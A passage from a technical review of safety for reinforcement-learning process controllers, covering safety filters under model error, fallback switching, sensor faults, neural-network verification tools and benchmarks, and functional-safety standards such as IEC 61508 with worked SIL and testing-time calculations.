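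This failure is fairly mild because the filter requires more cooling as the temperature rises. Even if the worst disturbance persists and the policy always proposes too little cooling, the temperature settles at 10.7 K. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses how barrier functions behave when the plant differs from the model in this way.

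The failure is much worse if the feed also becomes more reactive, so that deviations grow by 10 per cent a minute instead of 5. Full cooling can then overcome the worst disturbance only up to 7 K, but the filter would still let the policy take the reactor to 9.5 K, where no action can guarantee safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the assumed model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened limits, which always has a solution. It steers the plant back towards states where the original filter works, but this helps only if the real plant can still recover.

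The usual protection is a robust margin, which makes the filter satisfy its condition for every plant in a stated range. The table shows how much this margin reduces performance on a clean reactor with no disturbance and a policy that always proposes the least possible cooling. As in the previous section, each kelvin above setpoint is worth one point a minute.

| What the filter allows for | Highest safe temperature (K) | Resulting temperature (K) | Points lost |
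|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling effect exactly 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 | — |
| Cooling effect from 0.45 to 0.5 | 10 | 9.45 | 0.5% |
| Cooling effect from 0.3 to 0.5 | 10 | 9.3 | 2% |
| Same, with growth of 5 to 10% a minute | 7 | 6.1 | 36% |

As long as the reactor can still be held at 10 K, protecting against weaker cooling only requires the filter to cool a little more near the limit. The penalty is large in the last row because the safe set itself shrinks. Engineers can avoid using the widest margin all the time by measuring the cooling effect regularly and narrowing the assumed range to match. The guarantee then depends on the measurements as well as the mathematics, and it becomes statistical if each estimate has some chance of being wrong.

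### Trials with filters

Some of the filters that have run on physical equipment are very simple. In the occupied house in Indiana, Mulayim and colleagues barred every controller from setting the thermostat below 17 °C. This limit needed no model of the house because the thermostat and heat pump regulated the temperature, but it depended on both of them working. The blocked actions and fallback rule at the Darmstadt heating network, described earlier, were similarly simple.

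Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, let a DDPG agent learn to control a single-cylinder engine on a physical test bench. In this engine, compression ignites the fuel mixture without a spark. A real-time monitor supervised the agent's actions using nearest neighbours, a method that evaluates a new case by comparing it with the most similar recorded ones. Such a monitor can be built from measurements alone, but it has no equations for predicting what happens outside the range of those measurements.

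More elaborate filters have mostly run in simulation. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) compared heating policies for a building that was committed to adjusting its electricity demand when the grid required it. Without a filter, the policy would sometimes have failed to meet that commitment. With a filter, it complied with minimal loss of performance, and still cut costs by 64.5 per cent and improved thermal comfort by 45.5 per cent compared with fixed rules. However, an occasional failure to meet a grid commitment is far less serious than an overheated reactor.

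Devarakonda and colleagues describe a method by Bo and colleagues that uses a controlled invariant set both in offline training and online. In training, episodes start inside the set, and actions that take the system outside it are penalized. Online, a supervisor checks the policy's actions and retrains the policy whenever it proposes an unsafe one. If retraining doesn't produce a safe action within a fixed number of attempts, the supervisor takes one from a backup table. When a policy only chooses setpoints, the controller below it can act as the safety filter. The survey by Bloor and colleagues describes a version in which an MPC controller below the policy enforces the limits.

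A filter does not have to reduce performance in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not worsen the policy that RL eventually learns. This is plausible for the reactor because a filter with an exact model removes only actions that could cause a violation, which no safe policy could use. The losses in the table come from the margins, which also rule out actions that would have been safe on the real reactor.

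### Does the filter need the model that RL was meant to avoid?

Even when engineers need a model to build the filter, it can leave out everything that does not affect safety, so RL is still useful for learning what they cannot model in advance. In the hot-water tank, energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. The agent has to learn that relationship, but engineers can build the shield knowing only the limits on the flows.

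The reply is weaker for a reactor that can run away, because the filter's model must be accurate in conditions that engineers rarely observe. In the earlier version of the reactor, where the reaction speeds up as the temperature rises, a filter based on the original equation would still apply u = 0.95 at 9.5 K, and the temperature could reach 10.9 K. Engineers would not see this danger in plant records, so the filter needs laboratory data on the reaction or a generous margin. Like a learned policy, the filter's model goes out of date as the plant changes.

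Researchers have also tried to learn the filter itself. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter in the form of a small quadratic program and tests it on three simulated systems, including four connected water tanks. The filter doesn't need a hand-built model. However, the agent has to try some unsafe actions to learn which ones are unsafe, so training needs a simulator or a plant that can tolerate violations.

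*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that repairing a network's output to satisfy constraints may, in the worst case, be no faster than conventional optimisation. A plant with a complete and accurate model might as well use MPC. A filter makes most sense where engineers understand the few variables that affect safety well, but not the many that affect profit.

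### When the policy relies on the filter

A policy that trains with a filter may never learn to be safe without it. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score an unsafe proposal that the filter has replaced. If the agent gets the reward of the replacement action, training does not discourage unsafe proposals. If it gets a penalty, it learns to avoid them, but the final policy may still make some. The filter has to stay on after training in both cases.

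On the example reactor, a policy could learn to propose u = −4 constantly, with only the filter holding the temperature near 9.5 K. The filter would then be controlling the reactor, which would always operate at the edge of the safe set. If someone switched the filter off for maintenance, the temperature would reach 12 K in a minute.

Errors in the filter's model also matter much more for such a policy. With the deposits described above and random disturbances, the reactor would exceed its limit in about a third of all minutes. Under the same conditions, the rule u = x would always keep the reactor more than 7 K below its limit, so the filter's error would have no effect. A team should therefore record how often the filter intervenes and by how much, and treat frequent intervention as a fault in the policy even if no violation has occurred.

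Adding the filter only after training leaves the policy controlling a plant that responds differently from the one it learned on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore includes the filter in the training loop and also uses it to return the system to a safe state after each episode. The paper demonstrates this in simulation and on a real miniature quadrotor drone. Penalizing each correction in the reward would encourage the policy to stay away from the boundary.

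### Switching can disturb the plant

Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. A single false alarm would end the policy's use. Their version can hand control back to the policy, and it retrains the policy on the situations that caused the switch.

Returning control to the policy too soon causes another problem. Suppose the fallback takes over the example reactor above 7.1 K and returns control as soon as the temperature drops below that, while the policy keeps proposing u = −2. The fallback applies full cooling, the temperature falls below 7.1 K, the policy heats the reactor again, and the valve swings between −2 and 4 almost every minute. The reactor stays within its limits, but the valve wears out and the changing coolant flow disturbs other units. If the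 fallback kept control until the temperature fell below 3 K, it would take over only about once every eight minutes, though the temperature would swing further each time.

A filter that makes the smallest necessary change to the policy's action avoids most of this. With the same policy and no disturbance, the reactor settles at 9.5 K with the cooling steady at 0.95. Xu and colleagues give conditions under which the filtered action has no sudden jumps as the state changes. For equipment that can only be on or off, engineers can write a minimum holding time into the safety rules, as in the hot-water tank.

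### Sensor faults, and why the SIS stays

Every filter described here is designed on the assumption that the plant's state is known. Sha and colleagues stated the same assumption for Simplex in 1995. If the reactor's sensor reads 2 K too low, a true temperature of 9.5 K appears as 7.5 K. The filter then permits u = −3.25, and the temperature can reach 12.1 K. If the error is small and has a known maximum, the filter can add that maximum to each reading. For a maximum of 0.2 K, this raises the required cooling at a reading of 9.5 K from 0.95 to 1.37. Such a margin does not help if the sensor is stuck at 5 K, because the filter would never intervene.

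Engineers can add a second sensor and switch to the fallback when the two readings conflict, but the filter would still depend on the rest of the control system. It runs on the same kind of computer as the policy and acts through the same coolant valve. If the coolant pump stops, a command from the filter for full cooling will have no effect.

The SIS covers these failures because it shares none of that equipment. In a reactor example from *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020), the SIS shuts a feed valve, so it can stop the supply of reactants even when the cooling has failed. The standard for such systems requires this independence (see the section on safety standards). A working filter should make the SIS act less often, but it doesn't justify removing the SIS or raising its trip temperature.

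## Can a neural-network controller be proved safe?

A safety filter corrects an unsafe policy while the plant runs. Verification aims to prove beforehand that the policy meets a stated requirement in every state of a given set. Random tests can miss a fault that occurs only in a narrow band of temperatures, like the one in the earlier surrogate-tree example, but a correct proof covering the whole range can't miss it.

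### The network alone, and the network in the plant

Some requirements concern only the network. For example, an engineer might want to know whether the policy always applies at least 2 units of cooling when the example reactor is 8 K or more above setpoint. Checking this requires the network's weights and a range of inputs, but no model of the reactor. The check doesn't show whether 2 units are enough.

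To prove that the temperature stays within its limit, engineers have to analyze the *closed loop*, in which the network's output changes the plant's state and the new state becomes the network's next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) says that most research still treats networks in isolation and that the closed loop remains a key challenge.

Engineers can sometimes reduce the harder problem to the easier one. The safety filter in the previous section required u ≥ 2.1x − 19 at every temperature up to 10 K. If the network always satisfies that inequality, the reactor stays within its limit indefinitely under the same model, and the filter would never act. But this method requires a controlled invariant set, which is hard to calculate for a plant with many variables.

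### Bounding one step

Suppose the learned policy is

u = max(0, 0.8x − 4).

This policy is a neural network with one neuron, a common type called a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It adds no cooling when the reactor is less than 5 K above setpoint and opens the valve fully at 10 K above. The task is to prove that a reactor between 6 and 10 K above setpoint cannot be more than 10 K above it a minute later.

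*Interval bounds* are the simplest method. The lowest and highest inputs give the lowest and highest values of each neuron, which in turn give the range of the next layer, and so on to the output. Here 0.8x − 4 lies between 0.8 and 4, so u does too. The next temperature is 1.05x − 0.5u + w, and its upper bound combines the highest x, the lowest u and the worst disturbance:

1.05 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 10.6.

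The proof fails, although the policy is safe. The calculation combined a reactor at 10 K with the cooling that the policy applies at 6 K, which can never happen. Keeping the link between x and u removes the error. Between 6 and 10 K the neuron is always on, so u is exactly 0.8x − 4 and

next x = 1.05x − 0.5(0.8x − 4) + w = 0.65x + 2 + w.

The highest possible value is 6.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 9.0, and the proof succeeds.

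In a larger network, many neurons are on in one part of the input range and off in another, so no single formula covers the whole range. *Linear relaxation* encloses each such neuron between two straight lines. If x can be anywhere from 4 to 10, the policy satisfies

α(0.8x − 4) ≤ u ≤ 0.67x − 2.67,

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Both lines still depend on x, so the link survives through later layers. The choice of α matters a great deal. With α = 0 the upper bound on the next temperature is 11.0, and with α = 1 it is 9.0. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain that current tools tune these slopes automatically.

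Tools can treat curves in the plant's equations in the same way. In the version of the reactor whose reaction speeds up with temperature, the model has an extra 0.01x² term. Between 0 and 10 K, x² is at most 10x, so the next temperature is at most 0.75x + 2.5. At 10 K this bound is exactly 10.0, so the policy still respects the limit, but with no margin.

### Splitting the problem

Interval bounds also become tighter over smaller ranges. If the engineer splits the range at 8 K, the upper half has at least 2.4 units of cooling and a bound of 9.8, and the lower half has a bound of 8.5. Both are below 10, so this proof succeeds without any linear relaxation. Splitting the range into quarters lowers the worst bound to 9.4, and further splits bring it as close to 9.0 as needed.

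*Branch-and-bound* automates this. The program computes a bound for the whole range, and if the bound satisfies the requirement, the proof is finished. Otherwise the program looks for a counterexample, an actual state in which the policy breaks the requirement. If it finds none, it splits the range and repeats the process on each part. It can also split on a neuron, treating the on and off cases separately so that the neuron follows an exact straight line in each. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and a timeout leaves the policy's safety undecided.

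The number of cases can double with every split. A network with 100 undecided neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Halving the range of each state variable once in a plant with 100 of them can produce just as many. With good bounds, the program settles most branches early, but no method avoids this growth in the worst case.

### Why errors build up over time

*Reachability analysis* extends the proof over many steps. The program starts with the set of possible initial states, bounds the network's outputs over that set, and uses the plant model to enclose every possible next state. It checks this set against the limits, then uses it as the start of the next step. Each set is slightly too large, so the next calculation includes some states that the plant can't reach.

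Suppose the example reactor starts between 7 and 8 K. The table gives the upper bound on its temperature, in kelvin above setpoint.

| Minutes | x and u treated as independent | x and u linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 7.3 |

After four minutes the independent bound has passed the limit, while the hottest state the reactor can really reach has been falling all along.

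With several variables, errors arise even if the program handles the network perfectly. Many tools describe each set of possible states as a box, with a range for each variable. If the plant's dynamics rotate a square set by 45 degrees, the upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. After ten such steps, the sides are 32 times too long. Akinwande and colleagues reduce these errors by expressing later states in terms of the initial state and the disturbances, which preserves the links between variables and between steps. Their program, CLIPPER, can also split the set of states at an intermediate time. On two test problems, splitting only the initial states into the same number of pieces gave a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times as large.

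For the reactor, calculating a single step is enough to prove that the limit holds indefinitely. Because u is at least 0.8x − 4 at every temperature, any state up to 10 K leads to one no higher than 9 K a minute later. That state is still within the limit, so the same argument applies to every later step.

### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* proves stability without simulating the plant over time. It assigns each state a number V that is zero at the desired resting point and positive everywhere else, and V decreases with every step the plant takes. The plant must then approach the resting point, much as a ball that always loses height must end up at the bottom of a bowl.

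Without disturbances, the policy above brings the reactor to 5.71 K over its setpoint if it starts warmer than the setpoint. A natural candidate for a Lyapunov function is V = (x − 5.71)², where x is the temperature relative to the setpoint. V falls by 58 per cent a minute when x is between 5 and 10 K, and more slowly between 0 and 5 K. But at x = −1 it rises from 45.1 to 45.8, because the policy never heats the reactor and a mixture slightly below its setpoint keeps getting colder.

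A solver can find such states automatically, so engineers can train a policy and its certificate, V, together as two neural networks. Training penalises both networks at sampled states where V fails to decrease. The solver then searches the whole region for remaining violations, the trainer adds them to the data, and the cycle repeats until the solver proves that none are left. For the example reactor, training might arrive at u = 0.8x − 4 without the maximum, which heats the mixture below 5 K. V then falls by 58 per cent a minute everywhere from 0 to 10 K. With disturbances, V can't fall to zero, and the proof instead shows that the temperature settles within 1.43 K of the resting point.

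*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a test problem of this kind for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The problem's designers trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together, and replaced the drone's equations with a small network that approximates them. The result has 275 parameters and six inputs. The proof does not cover any difference between the approximation and the drone. Another set of problems covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. For these, the tools must check a safety certificate (similar in purpose to the barrier functions in the previous section) over all permitted states.

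### What the tools could do in 2026

Current tools are powerful when they verify a network alone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Time limits averaged under two and a half minutes per problem, and the largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108 problems. Engineers can also run α,β-CROWN from MATLAB, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates.

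Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Rounding is another problem, because it can make the same network give slightly different outputs on different computers. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a plant could require agreement between two independent tools and a margin much larger than any rounding error.

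Closed-loop proofs are far behind. Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools and 12 test systems in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition held in 2026. The controllers had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the plants had at most 12 state variables. The table gives run times for three of the tools on the same hardware. Results for the fourth, immrax, assume that the controller acts continuously, so they are not directly comparable.

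| System | States | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | unsolved | 67 | 825 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | unsolved |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | unsolved |
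| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unsolved | no result | unsolved |

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a system is to prove safe. CORA proved the drone safe in half a minute. CROWN-Reach divided the drone's initial states into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could prove the drone safe only for initial ranges a hundredth as wide. No tool solved the docking problem, even though it has only four states and simple dynamics. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the problem's safety rule, a speed limit that varies with distance.

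For the robot, the training method mattered more than the choice of verification tool. CORA verified the robust controller, which was trained on sets of possible states, about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points. A team that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training the policy.

A failed proof can also be useful if it produces a counterexample. Three tools each took under seven seconds to find starting states from which an aeroplane controller breaks its limits. A counterexample like this gives engineers a specific fault to repair, whereas a proof that fails because its bound is too loose does not.

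Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, using versions in which time advances in discrete steps. It proved six of the eight requirements that hold, more than any of the five tools it was compared with. On the car problem it took 0.5 seconds, while the two most similar earlier tools took 12 and 111 seconds. None of the six tools could verify the discrete-time version of the drone problem.

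### How far this is from a process unit

All 12 ARCH-COMP systems are vehicles or mechanical devices. Chemical reactors and columns differ from them in ways that matter for verification. Policy size is probably not the main obstacle, since the compressed-air policy described earlier is tiny compared with the largest networks in VNN-COMP.

The controller's developers tested it with selected combinations of pressure and demand. A verifier could check every combination in between, and might prove, for example, that the controller never raises output when the pressure is already above 8 bar. The proof would also need bounds on the values in the network's memory. Verification would catch some dangerous outputs, but would not show that the pressure stays below the limit.

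Proving a neural-network controller safe requires a model of the plant. A model of a distillation column has hundreds of state variables, while the largest systems in the ARCH-COMP verification competition have 12. The problems also cover short time spans. For a controller that acts once a minute, 50 steps cover less than an hour. The competition's longest problem, a pole balanced on a cart, has 500 steps, and the verification tool CORA solved it only when the range of starting values for each variable was cut to 40 per cent of its original width.

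The starting conditions are also narrow. In the car problem, the car in front starts at a speed between 32 and 32.2. The unicycle problem includes a disturbance, but it changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001. A process plant needs a proof that covers its whole operating range and disturbances large enough to affect its operation.

One energy problem in VNN-COMP comes closer to industrial scale. A network with up to 402 inputs and 680,000 parameters takes the electricity demand at different points in a power grid and predicts how the generators should run. Extra layers calculate how far that prediction would violate the physical balance of power or the limits on lines, generators and voltages. The verifier must prove that the worst violation stays within a tolerance when demand varies around a known case. However, the problem concerns a single moment, so errors cannot build up over time.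 Kaulen and colleagues also note that the assumed variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

Engineers could make a safety proof for a process unit manageable by modelling only what affects safety. A reactor's temperature, pressure and level might need fewer than 12 states, with everything else treated as a bounded disturbance. Bloor and colleagues note in their survey that large state spaces already lead engineers to divide control between layers and units, and a proof could follow the same divisions. The disturbance bounds are difficult to set because they must be wide enough to cover the real disturbances but narrow enough for the proof to succeed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists finding correct and useful abstractions of the environment as an open problem in verifying RL.

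### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a model, and small details of the model can change whether the controller meets its requirement. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum problem, three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The same controller failed in the immrax analysis, which used continuous updates, and in the discrete-time version that Akinwande and colleagues used.

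The specification may also be wrong. The proof that the example reactor never exceeds 10 K is correct, but the specification sets no lower limit. If the feed stays as cold as the model allows, the reactor falls from 5.71 K above its setpoint to below it in 16 minutes, and the reaction then keeps dying down even if the feed returns to normal. The verifier would still report success because it checks only the upper limit.

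Retraining invalidates the proof because it changes the network. If retraining lowered the policy's 0.8 to 0.5, the worst next temperature would rise from 9.0 to 10.5 K. Rerunning the verifier is easy when it takes seconds, but a policy that keeps learning in service would need a new proof before every update.

Defenders of verification reply that engineers can include many of these uncertainties in the model. Suppose deposits may reduce the effect of cooling to anywhere between 0.5 and 0.3. The worst next temperature is then 9.8 K, so one proof covers both the clean reactor and the fouled one. On the clean reactor, the proof also holds for any sensor that reads up to 2.5 K too low. But the two allowances share the same margin, so with fouled cooling the proof holds only for sensor errors up to about 0.8 K. As with the safety filter, no such allowance covers a stuck sensor.

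If the feed also becomes more reactive, so that deviations grow by 10 per cent a minute, the worst next temperature is 10.3 K and the proof fails. Engineers can guard against changes they did not include by comparing the measured temperature, at each step while the plant runs, with the range that the original model predicts. As long as every reading is accurate and within that range, a reactor that starts at 5.71 K cannot exceed 7.14 K, whatever has happened to the equipment. On the fouled, more reactive reactor with no disturbance, the third reading, 6.75 K, falls outside the range, but full cooling can still bring the temperature down from there.

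With unlucky disturbances, however, the first warning might not come until 7.84 K, and on this altered reactor full cooling can overcome the worst disturbance only below 7 K. If that disturbance persisted, the temperature would pass the limit 14 minutes after the warning, so operators would have to stop the feed within those 14 minutes or leave the SIS to do it.

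## How much evidence do safety standards demand, and can testing supply it?

A proof applies to a model of the plant, while safety standards require evidence about the plant itself. Engineers decide how often a dangerous failure may happen, then collect evidence that it will not happen more often. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern most of this work. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in every industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants.

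### From a hazard to a SIL

The first part of IEC 61508 sets out a safety lifecycle (IEC, 2010). It begins with a hazard and risk analysis, in which engineers assess what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences. From this they work out which safety functions the plant needs and how reliable each must be. They also use the analysis to assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL; ISA, 2024). Design, installation, operation, modification and decommissioning follow.

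| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 0.00001 to 0.000001 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000001 to 0.00000001 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000001 to 0.000000001 |

The middle column applies to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year, which includes most emergency shutdowns.

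Suppose the ordinary controls on the example reactor let the temperature pass its limit once in ten years. The SIS should then stop the feed. If it fails, a relief valve still prevents the vessel from bursting nine times out of ten. The company accepts one burst vessel in 20,000 years. The SIS may therefore fail in p of the cases where the reactor needs it, where

0.1 per year × p × 0.1 = 0.00005 per year.

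This gives p = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is SIL 2.

If a learned policy takes over and lets the temperature pass the limit once a year, the company should expect a burst vessel once in 2,000 years with the same SIS and relief valve. Although the policy isn't part of the SIS, restoring the original figure means the SIS must now fail no more than once in 2,000 times, which is SIL 3.

### What this means for the ordinary controls

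IEC 61511 limits how reliable engineers may assume a plant's ordinary controls to be. Unless these controls are built to the standard's requirements for safety systems, engineers must assume in the risk analysis that they cause at least 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years. The limit is the same whether a PID loop or a neural network runs the reactor, but engineers still need evidence that a new kind of controller fails that rarely.

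The SIS also has to keep working when the ordinary controls fail. According to the Czech database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, the ISO 13577 series requires the sensors of an industrial furnace's protective system to be independent of process control. The two systems may exchange operating information if this can't compromise the protection. A learned policy could therefore read the SIS's temperature measurement, but it should not be able to change the trip temperature or delay a shutdown.

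A plant needs to review the hazards again before it makes a modification. With a conventional controller, the modification might be a new setpoint or a replacement valve. Every retraining of a learned policy also counts as a modification, so a plant that retrains each quarter needs a hazard review each quarter.

### Why software does not get a failure rate

Valves and sensors wear out at random, so engineers can estimate how often they fail from records of thousands of similar devices. Software has what ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) calls *systematic failures*, which follow deterministically from some cause and which only a change to the design, or to something like the operating procedures, can remove. For example, a network that cuts the cooling in a narrow band of temperatures near 8 K will do so every time the reactor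 enters that band.

IEC 61508 therefore regulates software mainly by regulating how people develop it. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* describes measures and techniques graded by how much the safety function must achieve, and requirements for anyone who later modifies the software. Software is easier to bring into compliance if it has a clear specification, simple code and tests that engineers can trace to each requirement. A neural network has no specification for its individual weights, and nobody can review them line by line.

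The 2010 edition, which is still in force, mentions AI only briefly. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the software part neither recommends nor discourages AI at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at every higher level. The entry was written for software that uses AI to correct faults, not for learned controllers. It applies only to software in a safety function, so it does not stop a plant from using a learned policy for ordinary control with a conventional SIS above it.

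### What the newer documents add

TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function, AI that helps people design one, and AI that controls equipment protected by conventional safety functions. A learned policy under an ordinary SIS belongs to the last group. TR 5469 also covers protective measures, including a supervisor that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits and a mechanism for switching away from the AI. These correspond to the safety filters and fallback controllers described earlier.

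ISO/IEC also explains why learning in service is a particular problem. As a system keeps adjusting to new data, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. Because most of the new data comes from common conditions, the system may also get worse at handling rare but critical ones.

A further series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, says engineers should use the series together with the existing functional-safety standards. The series was still in draft in 2026, and the comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed in April.

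The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this work. IEC (2026) closed the final vote on the edition's first part on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft sorts software into classes. Existing standards can handle class I, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate set of methods yet. The draft scope that BSI published for the first part covers class I directly and class II only in combination with TS 22440. A small decision tree with a few readable rules might qualify as class I, but a large neural network is unlikely to.

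### Laws and government guidance

The requirements of European law also depend on whether the AI has a safety role. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a *safety component* as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain regulated products that need an outside assessment. Its supplier must then manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, among other duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as energy supply and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

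The Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an outside assessment for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and for machinery with such systems built in to perform safety functions. The directive it replaces had no such rule. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that neither the directive nor its related standards considered machine learning for safety-relevant behaviour. It is less clear how the regulation's wording applies to a network that stops learning before installation.

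A learned safety filter that the hazard analysis relies on would probably count as a safety component under these laws. A policy that only saves energy, with an independent SIS above it, probably would not, even in a power station. Cases in between are harder, such as a policy whose mistakes the SIS catches only some of the time, because the AI Act's definition includes components that are dangerous when they fail. Following IEC 61508 does not by itself show that a product complies with the law. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) explains that it is not a harmonised European standard, though a company can use it to support a declaration of compliance.

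In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, also issued voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends first checking whether an established technology would do the job. If not, operators should test the AI on dedicated equipment, then on a realistic system outside production, and only then in the plant. They should also set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or a person, and staff should keep the skills to run the plant by hand.

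CISA also advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. This suits a system like DeepThermal, where operators made each change themselves. It is harder to apply to a policy that moves a valve every minute, because a single bad output can break a limit before an operator can review it. CISA acknowledges that problems can escalate before operators notice them. For AI that is actively changing control logic, it suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. In practice, automatic protection then responds to the immediate danger, and people decide what to do next.

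The guidance gives no figure for how much testing is enough. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that most international AI standards are written for office and business computing.

### How long would a plant have to run?

The obvious way to get evidence is to run the policy and count its failures. Suppose failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently of one another. The chance of getting through n hours without one is

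P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn).

If the policy has run for n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of λ that would give such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

To show that failures happen no more than once in some period, a plant has to run for three times that period without a failure. This is the *rule of three*.

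| Claim | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|
| At most one failure a week | 3 weeks |
| At most one failure a year | 3 years |
| At most one failure in ten years | 30 years |
| At most 0.00001 failures an hour (SIL 1) | 34 years |
| At most 0.000001 failures an hour (SIL 2) | 342 years |

The Yokogawa field test described in the next section lasted 840 hours. A failure-free run of that length supports a rate of at most 0.0036 failures an hour, or about 31 a year, while the original analysis of the example reactor assumed one in ten years. The data-centre policy described earlier ran for more than 2,000 hours without a temperature violation, which supports a rate of at most one violation every 28 days. The true rates may be far lower, but the running times alone are too short to show it.

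If one failure occurs in n hours of testing, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 4.74/n, so showing a rate below 0.00001 an hour would take 54 years.

These figures depend on several assumptions, and plants can easily break them:

- The policy stays the same. Hours from before a retraining tell engineers little about the new network unless they can show that it behaves like the old one.
- The test conditions match later use. A run of 840 hours lasts 35 days, so it can't include both summer and winter. If the coolant pump fails once a year on average, there is only a 9 per cent chance that it fails during the test.
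- The failure rate is constant. Deposits on the cooling surfaces can raise it month by month.
- Somebody notices every failure. If a filter or an operator corrects a dangerous action and nobody records it, the policy's record looks clean when it isn't.

In principle, 34 identical plants could supply the 34 years of evidence in one year. But if they all share a fault that appears only in a heatwave, it will not show up in a mild year.

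A conventional SIS avoids most of this problem because engineers can test it on demand. They can simulate a high temperature at the sensor and check whether the feed valve closes. About 300 successes in a row support the claim that the chance of failure is below 1 in 100, and the manufacturer may have records from thousands of identical valves. A policy has to respond correctly to many different states and sequences of events, so a few hundred repetitions of one test provide much less evidence of its reliability.

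### Getting more from each test

Engineers learn little from most hours of normal running, because nothing difficult happens. Stress tests concentrate on the conditions where the policy is likely to fail. Suppose plant records show one serious cooling upset every 1,000 hours, and engineers have good reason to think that the policy can only fail during an upset. Its failure rate will then stay below 0.00001 an hour if it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of upsets. By the rule of three, 300 simulated upsets without a failure would support a claim that it meets this limit. If each upset takes four simulated hours, the test covers 1,200 hours instead of 300,000.

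The saving comes from the engineers' two assumptions. If upsets are twice as common as they assumed, the bound doubles. If the policy can also fail in calm conditions, for example because of the narrow band near 8 K, the test may miss those failures completely.

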